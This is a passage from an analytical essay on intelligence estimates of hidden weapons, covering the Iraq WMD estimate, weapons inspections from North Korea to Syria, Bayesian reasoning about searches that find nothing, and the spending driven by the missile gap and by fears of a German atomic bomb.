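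The two dissenters disagreed on the larger question of whether Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme. As the Senate Intelligence Committee noted, only INR disputed that it had. Energy accepted the conclusion despite rejecting the most important evidence for it. Nobody made Energy explain why, because the drafters needed each agency's verdict and Energy had agreed. Jervis suspects that its analysts were relying on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, since a technical fault had kept a CIA cable discrediting those reports from reaching them. INR called the same reports "highly dubious". A reader who counted the agencies in favour would have included Energy without learning that it had a different and possibly worse reason.

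The CIA's position came largely from one analyst with a background in the enrichment industry, who decided as soon as he saw the tubes that they were for centrifuges. His superiors put his conclusion into the President's Daily Brief before other agencies could examine the tubes, and then found it awkward to back down. George Tenet, the CIA's director, apparently did not learn of the dispute until the agencies were drafting the estimate.

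The public had no chance to weigh the disagreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, the unclassified version did not mention the dissents by Energy and INR on the nuclear question. It used phrases such as "most analysts believe" instead, and left out the box that gave a level of confidence for the main judgements. Some officials with access to the secret version may also have missed the doubts. The CIA's John McLaughlin said in 2004, in remarks carried by PBS, that it had been a significant error to publish the summary at the front without enough caveats, since some readers apparently never reached the full text that contained them.

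### Would a better method have reversed the judgement?

Jervis thinks it would not. In his view, the estimate was plausible but held with far too much confidence. Analysts who avoided every error above should still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical, and perhaps biological, weapons. They should have added that the evidence was thin and that most of the case came from Iraq's past behaviour. Saddam had used chemical weapons and had the money, technicians and motive to make more. He also had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors.

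Saddam had given up the weapons but wanted Iran to keep fearing them. His scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared what he would do if he found out. Jervis points out that before the war nobody, including its opponents, proposed anything close to this explanation.

Others put more of the blame on the reasoning. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice-chairman, wrote that the estimate's foundations were too weak to support its key judgements. Another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the October estimate marked a dramatic shift from assessments before 2002, which had been generally accurate and cautious, especially about the nuclear programme. *Case Study* quotes an example from October 1997, in which analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material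 for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and wrote that they could not be certain whether the starting point was "in the past or future".

Jervis replies that much of the shift followed new information. Curveball's detailed reports began to arrive in 2000, and the CIA's analysis of the tubes dates from the spring of 2001, before the agencies came under significant political pressure. This explains the shift but does little to excuse it, because a better method would have given both pieces of evidence less weight. Jervis more or less concedes this. Without Curveball, he writes, the agencies would almost certainly have said that little was known about any biological stockpile. Had a different analyst studied the tubes, the CIA would probably have ended up near INR's position.

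He also stresses, in a letter to the New York Review of Books, that as far as anyone can tell every intelligence service reached similar conclusions, even in countries that opposed the war. This is good evidence that the American agencies did not need pressure from the White House to go wrong, but weaker evidence that their conclusion was reasonable. The services had some information of their own, but their agreement was partly circular reporting, since several of them had Curveball's reports and all of them knew the same history of Iraqi obstruction.

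The benefit of more careful analysis seems to differ by weapon. INR had the same evidence on the nuclear programme as the other agencies and found that it did not make a compelling case, though INR did not rule a programme out. A better judgement was therefore clearly available in October 2002. On biological weapons, better vetting would have returned the agencies to their earlier view that Iraq could have them. Jervis is most convincing on chemical weapons, where the judgement relied heavily on Iraq's record and on stocks it had failed to account for. Careful analysts would have been less sure but probably still wrong.

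### Tests of the proposed remedies

The best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists the rival explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. If an analyst had done this for the tubes, he could have seen that the secrecy of the purchase was consistent with both rockets and centrifuges, and so did not help to choose between them. Official British and American handbooks recommend ACH.

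The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has done poorly in experiments. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work without it. The analysts judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from evidence with known statistics, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the analysts trained in ACH were slightly less accurate than the others. These analysts were also less likely to use the prior probabilities that the task supplied, and their own probabilities were more likely to break basic rules, such as the rule that the chances of all the possible answers add up to 100%.

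The design of ACH may explain that last result. ACH has no step for entering a prior, and analysts using it are meant to concentrate on evidence against each hypothesis and largely ignore evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues point out that it will therefore depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much likelier than others, as was the case in this experiment. An analyst who hears that a small, poor country has a secret uranium plant also starts with one hypothesis much likelier than the other.

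Other trials of ACH have also had poor results. Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher, found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It also did not stop the order in which people saw the evidence from affecting their conclusions. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. People who used ACH still did no better than those who used no technique. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that laying out the evidence in an ACH-style table did not make people less biased. Most of the military analysts in their second study showed no confirmation bias to begin with.

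These were short exercises with artificial problems, so they don't show that ACH would fail a team that spent weeks on a real question. The technique may still be worth using to make an analyst write down an alternative he would otherwise have skipped, which nobody did for Iraq. But Dhami and colleagues object that because ACH takes the evidence one row at a time, it discourages analysts from asking whether two items depend on each other. This matters a great deal for hidden stockpiles, because a table with Curveball's reports in ten rows would make one source look like ten pieces of evidence.

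Mandel and colleagues got better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because individual mistakes partly cancel out, so it would have done much less for the October 2002 estimate, where the analysts had made the same mistake.

Intelligence analysts are generally decent forecasters. A 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. It measured calibration, which is good if events that analysts call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration was very good, and when the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious.

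Assessments written in words are harder to check than the Canadian forecasts, which could be scored because they came with numbers. Butler's review found that readers saw a fine distinction between "likely" and "probable", but the people writing the assessments used the two interchangeably.

It is unclear how far this good record extends to hidden stockpiles. Analysts can learn from a forecast about an election or a ceasefire because they find out within months whether it was right, but a judgement that a country is hiding weapons may go unchecked for decades. In Iraq's case, only an invasion settled the question. Even with a good average record, many judgements that share an assumption could fail together and lead to disaster.

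## How inspectors test a report on the ground

The most direct way to test a report that names a place is to go there and look. Few governments let foreigners walk around their military sites, so inspectors first need to secure access through a treaty, a Security Council resolution or a negotiated deal.

### Who can demand an inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make them. Before 1991 its inspectors could visit only places that a government had declared. Hans Blix, who ran the agency at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that after the Gulf War the agency recognised this was inadequate. Tips from spies had been close to taboo. Leslie Thorne, a veteran inspector, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* that his neck "would have been wrung" if he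 had hinted at getting information from an intelligence agency.

The agency has one rarely used power, the special inspection, which it can request if it considers that the state's own information and the results of routine visits are not enough for it to do its job. It doesn't need another government to complain first, but it does need the state to let the inspectors in. If the state refuses, the agency's board can find it in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council.

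The IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor's secrets. In 1993 the agency requested one in North Korea, at two buildings suspected of storing nuclear waste, according to Time's *Bomb Brigades*. The waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really separated. North Korea refused, and the agency's board declared it in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. The matter went to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get into the buildings. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

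Special inspections have stayed rare, partly because the board expected them to be. Requesting one is also close to making a public accusation, and if a state refuses, the agency can do little except turn to the Security Council. Since 1997 the agency has had a milder option, the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to some undeclared places.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The accused state can still cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. About two days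 can also pass between the formal notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter, and another three before they get inside.

No member has ever used this right. An accuser has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which may expose its source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but has not requested an inspection.

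*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection would have been a sensible way to find out whether the sites held chemical weapons, but it could not have served the coalition's other purpose of punishing Syria and deterring it from using such weapons again.

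### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States had to bargain for its best-known visit to a suspect site. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountainside, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). The site, Kumchang-ri, is about 40 km from the Yongbyon nuclear centre. US agencies believed that North Korea meant to build a reactor there and a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel, and that the work would take two to six years to finish. This would have breached the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its nuclear programme.

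The evidence visible to outsiders was suggestive at best. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists pipelines and tunnels visible since 1989, enough excavated soil for a reactor hall, dams that could have supplied cooling water, and a military construction crew that had also built Yongbyon. An army building a large bunker for another reason might have used the same crew and left similar piles of soil. Even so, by October a South Korean opposition politician was claiming that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

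North Korea first asked for $300 million to let American inspectors into the suspect site. On 16 March 1999 it settled for a potato-farming project, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. The United States also sent food, which it insisted was humanitarian and unrelated to the visit. NTI treats the food as payment for access and puts it at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. But the United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, so the increase was about 100,000 tons. Nobody can tell how much of the other 500,000 tons North Korea would have received without a deal.

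Fourteen Americans examined the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and crossed them several times on a route they chose. They found almost nothing but bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department's statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant. The tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a reactor and poorly designed for a plutonium plant, although North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work.

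Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, so the North Koreans might have removed something. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage when the North Koreans would have installed any relevant equipment. The measurements are a better answer, because a government cannot reshape a mountain tunnel as quickly as it can remove equipment. A second team found the tunnels still empty in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

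The visits never established what the tunnels were for. North Korean officials had first said they were for food storage and later for national security. The visits also provided no information about the rest of the country. In 2010 North Korea showed an American scientist a working uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which used a different route to a bomb.

### The search of Iraq in 2002 and 2003

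Iraq had less freedom to bargain, because Security Council resolutions after the Gulf War allowed inspectors to go anywhere, ask to see anyone, check with foreign suppliers and receive intelligence from other governments. The IAEA handled the nuclear side, and the UN commission UNMOVIC, which Blix now led, looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The two bodies carried out 968 inspections between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

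UNMOVIC kept its destinations secret. On the evening before a visit, the chief inspector told the Iraqis when and where to send an escort, but not where the team was going. Blix never found any sign that the Iraqis had known a destination in advance, and they never denied his inspectors access. He took tips from intelligence agencies but told them little beyond what his teams had found at the sites the agencies named. UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM, had been disgraced after it came out that some of its inspectors were also working for intelligence services.

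In Iraq, the inspectors' methods on site depended on the claim. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples by 14 February 2003, and the three-quarters that laboratories had tested matched Iraq's declarations. For missiles, they checked the design. Experts concluded that the Al Samoud 2 could fly further than the permitted 150 km, and Iraq destroyed 72 of the missiles under supervision.

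Records were harder to work with. Inspectors used a "material balance", in which they took the weapons Iraq said it had once had, subtracted those it had used in its war with Iran or destroyed, and tried to account for the rest. Blix believed the Iraqis kept good records, so he grew suspicious when the figures did not add up. He later thought they had simply buried things in a hurry at the end of the Gulf War without writing everything down.

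Inspectors could sometimes make up for missing records by digging. Excavations by UNSCOM and UNMOVIC eventually accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. Inspectors could count bomb fragments, but Blix doubted whether anyone could work out how much liquid the Iraqis had poured into the ground a decade earlier.

Interviews were the least productive method. UNMOVIC and the IAEA asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists privately but managed to do so with only 14. Many witnesses wanted an Iraqi official present so that they could prove they had revealed nothing. American officials urged Blix to take scientists and their families abroad, but he pointed out that they would still have relatives in Iraq whom the regime could punish. Inspectors would also have been unable to tell a scientist who truthfully said there were no weapons from one who was too frightened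 to reveal them.

### Where the tips led

Foreign intelligence agencies knew little about where to look in Iraq. Blix recalled that UNMOVIC received about 100 site suggestions and had time to visit about 30. Inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction on those visits. In June 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found anything in only three cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003).

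British officials told the Iraq Inquiry that Britain had given inspectors intelligence about 19 sites, and that the inspectors had visited about ten and found something at four. Two held illegal imports unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. At the third, inspectors found undeclared engines for the Al Samoud 2 missile, and at the fourth, a scientist's house, they found documents about producing nuclear weapons. Butler's review counted only seven full visits, one partial visit and one survey with ground-penetrating radar.

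Whether four out of ten is a good score depends on what counts as a hit. The finds are some evidence that Britain's informants knew about things Iraq was hiding, but much weaker evidence that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, because a state without them can still hide missile engines. Blix made a similar objection when he read the officials' testimony.

Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, changed his view as the search went on. In January 2003 inspectors found empty chemical warheads at a site that Iraq had declared, and he wondered whether there were many more still hidden. When his teams kept finding only fragments, he began to think these were the remains of an arsenal broken up long ago. On 20 February he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he still thought there were banned items in Iraq but had less faith in the intelligence. He added that it would be paradoxical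 to invade with 250,000 men and find very little.

By mid-January, UNMOVIC inspectors had covered 13 major "facilities of concern" identified by American and British intelligence and reported no sign of renewed weapons work, according to the Associated Press's *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*. American officials objected that UNMOVIC had visited only a tenth of the sites the CIA suspected, but the agencies presumably gave inspectors their best tips early.

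### The Niger documents

Inspectors can also test a report without visiting the place it describes. The IAEA's team in Iraq followed up leads from national governments, its former deputy for analysis recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. One lead was a set of letters that appeared to record a deal for Niger to supply Iraq with 500 tons of uranium a year. The United States gave the agency copies in February 2003.

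The inspectors compared the documents with genuine letters from Niger's government and soon found mistakes in the letterheads, signatures and dates. A letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. The inspectors found much of this with little more than an internet search. They also interviewed the Iraqi diplomat who had visited Niger in 1999, and he said he had gone to invite its president to Baghdad. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

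American officials had held copies of the letters since October 2002 and could have made the same comparison four months earlier. The forgery made the letters worthless as evidence but did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium in Africa. Britain said its claim rested on separate intelligence, and Butler's review accepted this. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

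### How much an empty search proves

Bayes' rule gives a formula for how far a search that finds nothing should lower an analyst's probability. Call the prior probability that the stockpile exists p, and the chance that the search would find it if it exists d. If inspectors find nothing,

remaining probability = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that the stockpile exists and the inspectors miss it. The denominator is the total chance that they find nothing, either because they miss the stockpile or because there is none.

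Suppose there is a 50% chance that a stockpile exists (p) and an 80% chance that a search finds it if it does (d). In 100 such cases, 50 have a stockpile and the inspectors find 40 of them. Of the 60 searches that find nothing, 10 missed a real stockpile, so the probability that one exists after an empty search is 10 in 60, or about 17%. If a second, independent search with the same chance of success also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%.

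The weakness of this calculation is d, because no experiment can measure how often inspectors find hidden stockpiles. Even for a single site, d combines several chances. If there is a 90% chance that the report names the right place, an 80% chance that the goods are still there and a 90% chance that inspectors would recognise them, d is about 65%. It also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Blix thought nuclear programmes were the easiest to uncover, because each part implies others, and biological ones probably the hardest. In the early 1990s his predecessors at UNSCOM found suspicious fresh paint in Iraqi buildings but did not catch anyone making biological weapons.

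For a whole country, d, the chance that a visit finds a stockpile that exists, can be little better than a guess. The Iraq Inquiry records that British analysts thought finding a "smoking gun" without Iraqi cooperation would probably take intelligence, skill, an Iraqi mistake and some luck, which suggests a low d for each visit. A government might be 90% sure that Iraq had a stockpile, and then 30 independent visits to suggested sites might find no weapons. The government should now be about 28% sure if d was 10% for each visit, but about 83% sure if d was 2%. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree, after the same 30 visits, about whether Iraq probably had a stockpile.

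The visits were not independent either. Searches often fail for the same reason, such as a wrong map, a leak in the inspectors' office or a hiding place that nobody has thought of. Suppose that the 20% chance of missing the stockpile in the first example includes a 10% chance that it is somewhere no inspector will ever look. After a second failed search, the probability that the stockpile exists is then 10%, not 4%, and a hundred more would not bring it below 9%. Searching in a different way is usually better than repeating the same search.

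Even so, d is rarely zero, and Blair went too far when he told Parliament on 18 March 2003 that it was "palpably absurd" to suppose that Saddam had secretly destroyed his weapons. His officials had heard Blix say, apparently in front of ministers, that the missing agents might not exist.

### Dair Alzour, where the evidence was gone

A government that expects inspectors can lower d by destroying the evidence first. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States announced in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the same spot.

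IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008, nine months after the bombing. A visit before the bombing would almost certainly have settled the question, since nobody can quickly hide a reactor. But neither Israel nor the United States had told the agency about the building, and ElBaradei complained that they should have. The inspectors could still take samples, and these contained particles of chemically processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely, and Syria refused to let the inspectors return.

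In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It relied heavily on photographs from before the bombing and on information from governments, because the samples alone could not show what had stood there. The board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency never requested a special inspection. In 2025 it reported that samples taken the year before at one of three other sites also contained processed uranium.

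Unlike Iraq's empty sites, Syria's behaviour was fair evidence against it. A large building had stood at Dair Alzour, and Syria removed what was left of it and then refused inspectors further visits. An innocent government might do this to protect a military secret, but a government hiding a reactor is much more likely to do so.

### Checking a whole declaration

Checking a named site is far easier than verifying completeness, which means showing that a state has declared everything it has. The Americans had to decide whether one set of tunnels at Kumchang-ri contained a reactor, while the IAEA had to work out whether South Africa had left anything out of its declaration.

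South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the agency an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors then had to satisfy themselves that South Africa had built no other bombs and that its inventory included all its bomb material.

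The highly enriched uranium in South Africa's bombs had come from one plant, and the country had kept the plant's operating records. Inspectors used these records to estimate how much the plant could have made and compared the result with the inventory. They also interviewed former staff, visited the buildings where the weapons had been made and watched workers disable the shafts that South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. The government had invited them to go anywhere they reasonably asked to. In September 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

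That is weaker than saying that it was complete, because the arithmetic leaves a margin of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enrichment plant has left 400 tons of waste uranium, and that inspectors can measure its content of uranium-235, the useful isotope, only to within 0.01 percentage points. Their estimate of the uranium-235 in the plant's product is then uncertain by 40 kg, which is more than the 25 kg, in highly enriched form, that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Cooperation helped because inspectors could check the figures against daily records and question the people who wrote them. They could do much less of this in Iraq.

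Iraq, South Africa and North Korea together led to the Additional Protocol, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Blix thought that inspectors should also have judged a country as a whole, giving some credit for openness and good reporting, instead of pursuing every last item its books did not explain. Critics had complained that the IAEA spent more time on Canada than on Libya. The agency answered that its inspectors, like airport security staff, had to examine everyone in the same way. Both arguments have some force, since a state planning to cheat would have good reason to appear as open as South Africa.

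## What governments spent on hidden threats that did not exist

In the late 1950s, the United States had to decide how many missiles to build with no inspectors in the Soviet Union and U-2 spy plane photographs of only part of the country. Fear of a Soviet lead pushed the number up, much as fear of a German atomic bomb had started the Manhattan Project and fear of Iraqi weapons later helped start the Iraq War. In each case, the government might have spent the money even without that fear.

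### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

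The agencies knew a lot about Soviet missile tests because they could monitor the test range and thought they detected nearly every successful launch. They knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were building or where they were deploying them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the weapon was too important to leave them out.

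*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and that a CIA paper accepted this as fact that June. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating, and he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

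The agencies had earlier used the same figure of 500 to predict how many bombers the Soviets would have by 1961, as Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written about nuclear strategy, pointed out at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. That forecast came partly from counting aircraft at a 1955 air show, where the Soviets had flown the same bombers past several times. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many. Analysts who assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States could have taken this as a reason to doubt their assumption, but they concluded that the Soviets had switched to missiles, and they kept the figure of 500.

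Doubts about the missiles began when the Soviets carried out fewer tests than expected. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash programme. But the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 were still far too high, as Parkinson and Potter show by comparing them with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

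| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | All agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies' range assumed the output of one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these missiles and wait for a better one, but analysts expected wide deployment because the Soviets kept testing the missile. This first missile was reliable but cumbersome, and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long.

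Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Launch sites might lie in areas that the U-2 had not photographed, but that did not explain why there was so little sign of the other activity. The Air Force answered that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. In the spring of 1960, a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The estimators rightly decided that the lack of evidence did not prove there were no missiles, but it should still have lowered their estimates.

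On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The agencies' next estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA's director predicted 400, and the Army and Navy predicted 200.

Photographs from CORONA, a secret satellite programme, settled the dispute. CORONA returned its first usable film later that August and first photographed an ICBM site in December. By the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two missile complexes in its pictures. They could also rule out many of the places on their list, because Soviet sites looked much like the launch pads at the test range. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile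 gap was a hoax, but Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have settled the dispute.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The correction had taken three years and nine months, and even the new estimate was too high. But the agencies forecast much more accurately once they had photographs of just over half of the likely areas. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The Air Force expected about 250.

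The Soviet Union still looked like a threat, because the new evidence supported the agencies' earlier estimate that 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles were in place, most of them within range of Europe.

### What the missile gap paid for

In December 1957 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an extra $1.26 billion that year for missiles, Polaris missile submarines, systems for detecting an attack and the dispersal of bombers to more bases. President Eisenhower replied that about two-thirds of the supplementary funds were "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need", and McElroy agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). If Eisenhower meant the whole $1.26 billion, about $840 million was mainly to reassure the public.

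Public debate made it difficult to spend less. Critics compared the missiles that the Soviet Union could build with those that the United States planned to build. In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that he would now give the number of missiles the Soviets would probably build. The change was sensible, but senators suspected that the administration had made it to hide the gap. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year, and the Arms Control Association faults him for preferring the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day calls it a myth that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president.

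In early February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, briefed reporters on his review of the country's defences. The New York Times reported the next morning that the review had found no evidence of a missile gap. Kennedy was furious and rang McNamara, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*.

Seven weeks later Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles anyway. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he requested $1.34 billion for Polaris, to pay for 29 submarines instead of 19, and proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. He argued that deterrence did not depend on a simple count of missiles, and that the United States needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack. He had a point, because McNamara's review, published by the State Department, found that the country relied on bombers at about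 60 bases, two-thirds of them normally unprotected. This weakness would have mattered even if the two sides had equal numbers of missiles.

The planned programme was still large after the estimate improved. In the autumn of 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force that included 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Long-range nuclear forces would cost $31.3 billion over five years. McNamara put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers; 25 was the top of the agencies' new range, and 50 was the Air Force's dissenting figure. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles. Meeting the Air Force's and Navy's requests would have added almost $10 billion, and McNamara calculated that the extra forces would destroy few additional targets.

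It is hard to say how many of the 1,000 missiles were due to fear of a missile gap. In a comment on a later version of the plan, published by the State Department, an official noted that McNamara's arguments kept changing while his numbers stayed the same, and suspected that these were the lowest the services would accept. Public fear of the gap probably caused much of the extra spending in 1957. By 1961 the gap was at most a background reason for a programme that McNamara defended on other grounds, although years of alarm had made a much smaller force politically difficult.

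### The German atomic bomb

Fears of a German atomic bomb were better founded. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The letter offered little evidence that Germany was building one, only that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to an institute in Berlin that was repeating American experiments with uranium.

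Roosevelt appointed a committee, and its first grant for experiments was $6,000. The large sums came only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. By the time the Americans decided to build factories, they had learned that the physics probably worked. This made their slight evidence about Germany far more alarming, though they had not learned much more about Germany since the first grant.

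Germany did have an atomic research programme, but it was small. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Physicists carried on working towards a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Those who feared a German bomb were therefore right that a programme existed but wrong about its scale and aim.

By early 1944 British intelligence officers doubted that Germany was making a large effort, but the Americans wanted firmer proof. In 1943 they had created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. The following April the team found the last German experimental reactor in a cave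 at Haigerloch and dug up its uranium from a nearby field. Establishing that there was no German bomb had taken more than five years, and the proof came only once Allied troops were in Germany.

The Manhattan Project continued after Strasbourg because it had acquired other purposes. The committee overseeing it had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The money already spent was another reason to finish. James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Joseph Rotblat was unusual among the scientists in leaving once he learned that there was no German bomb.

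The German threat was a cause of the project. Without it, Szilard probably would not have pressed for the letter in 1939, and the United States might not have started in time to have a bomb by 1945. But the threat does not explain why the project continued after November 1944.

### The search of Iraq and the cost of the war

The Iraq Survey Group looked for Iraq's weapons from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. It had about 1,400 staff at its height. The New York Times reported in October 2003 that the search had already cost at least $300 million and that the Bush administration wanted another $600 million. UNSCOM, the UN's inspection body in Iraq in the 1990s, had cost roughly $10–15 million a year, not counting the staff and helicopters that governments lent it. The $900 million spent or requested for the Survey Group would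 have covered that budget for at least 60 years.

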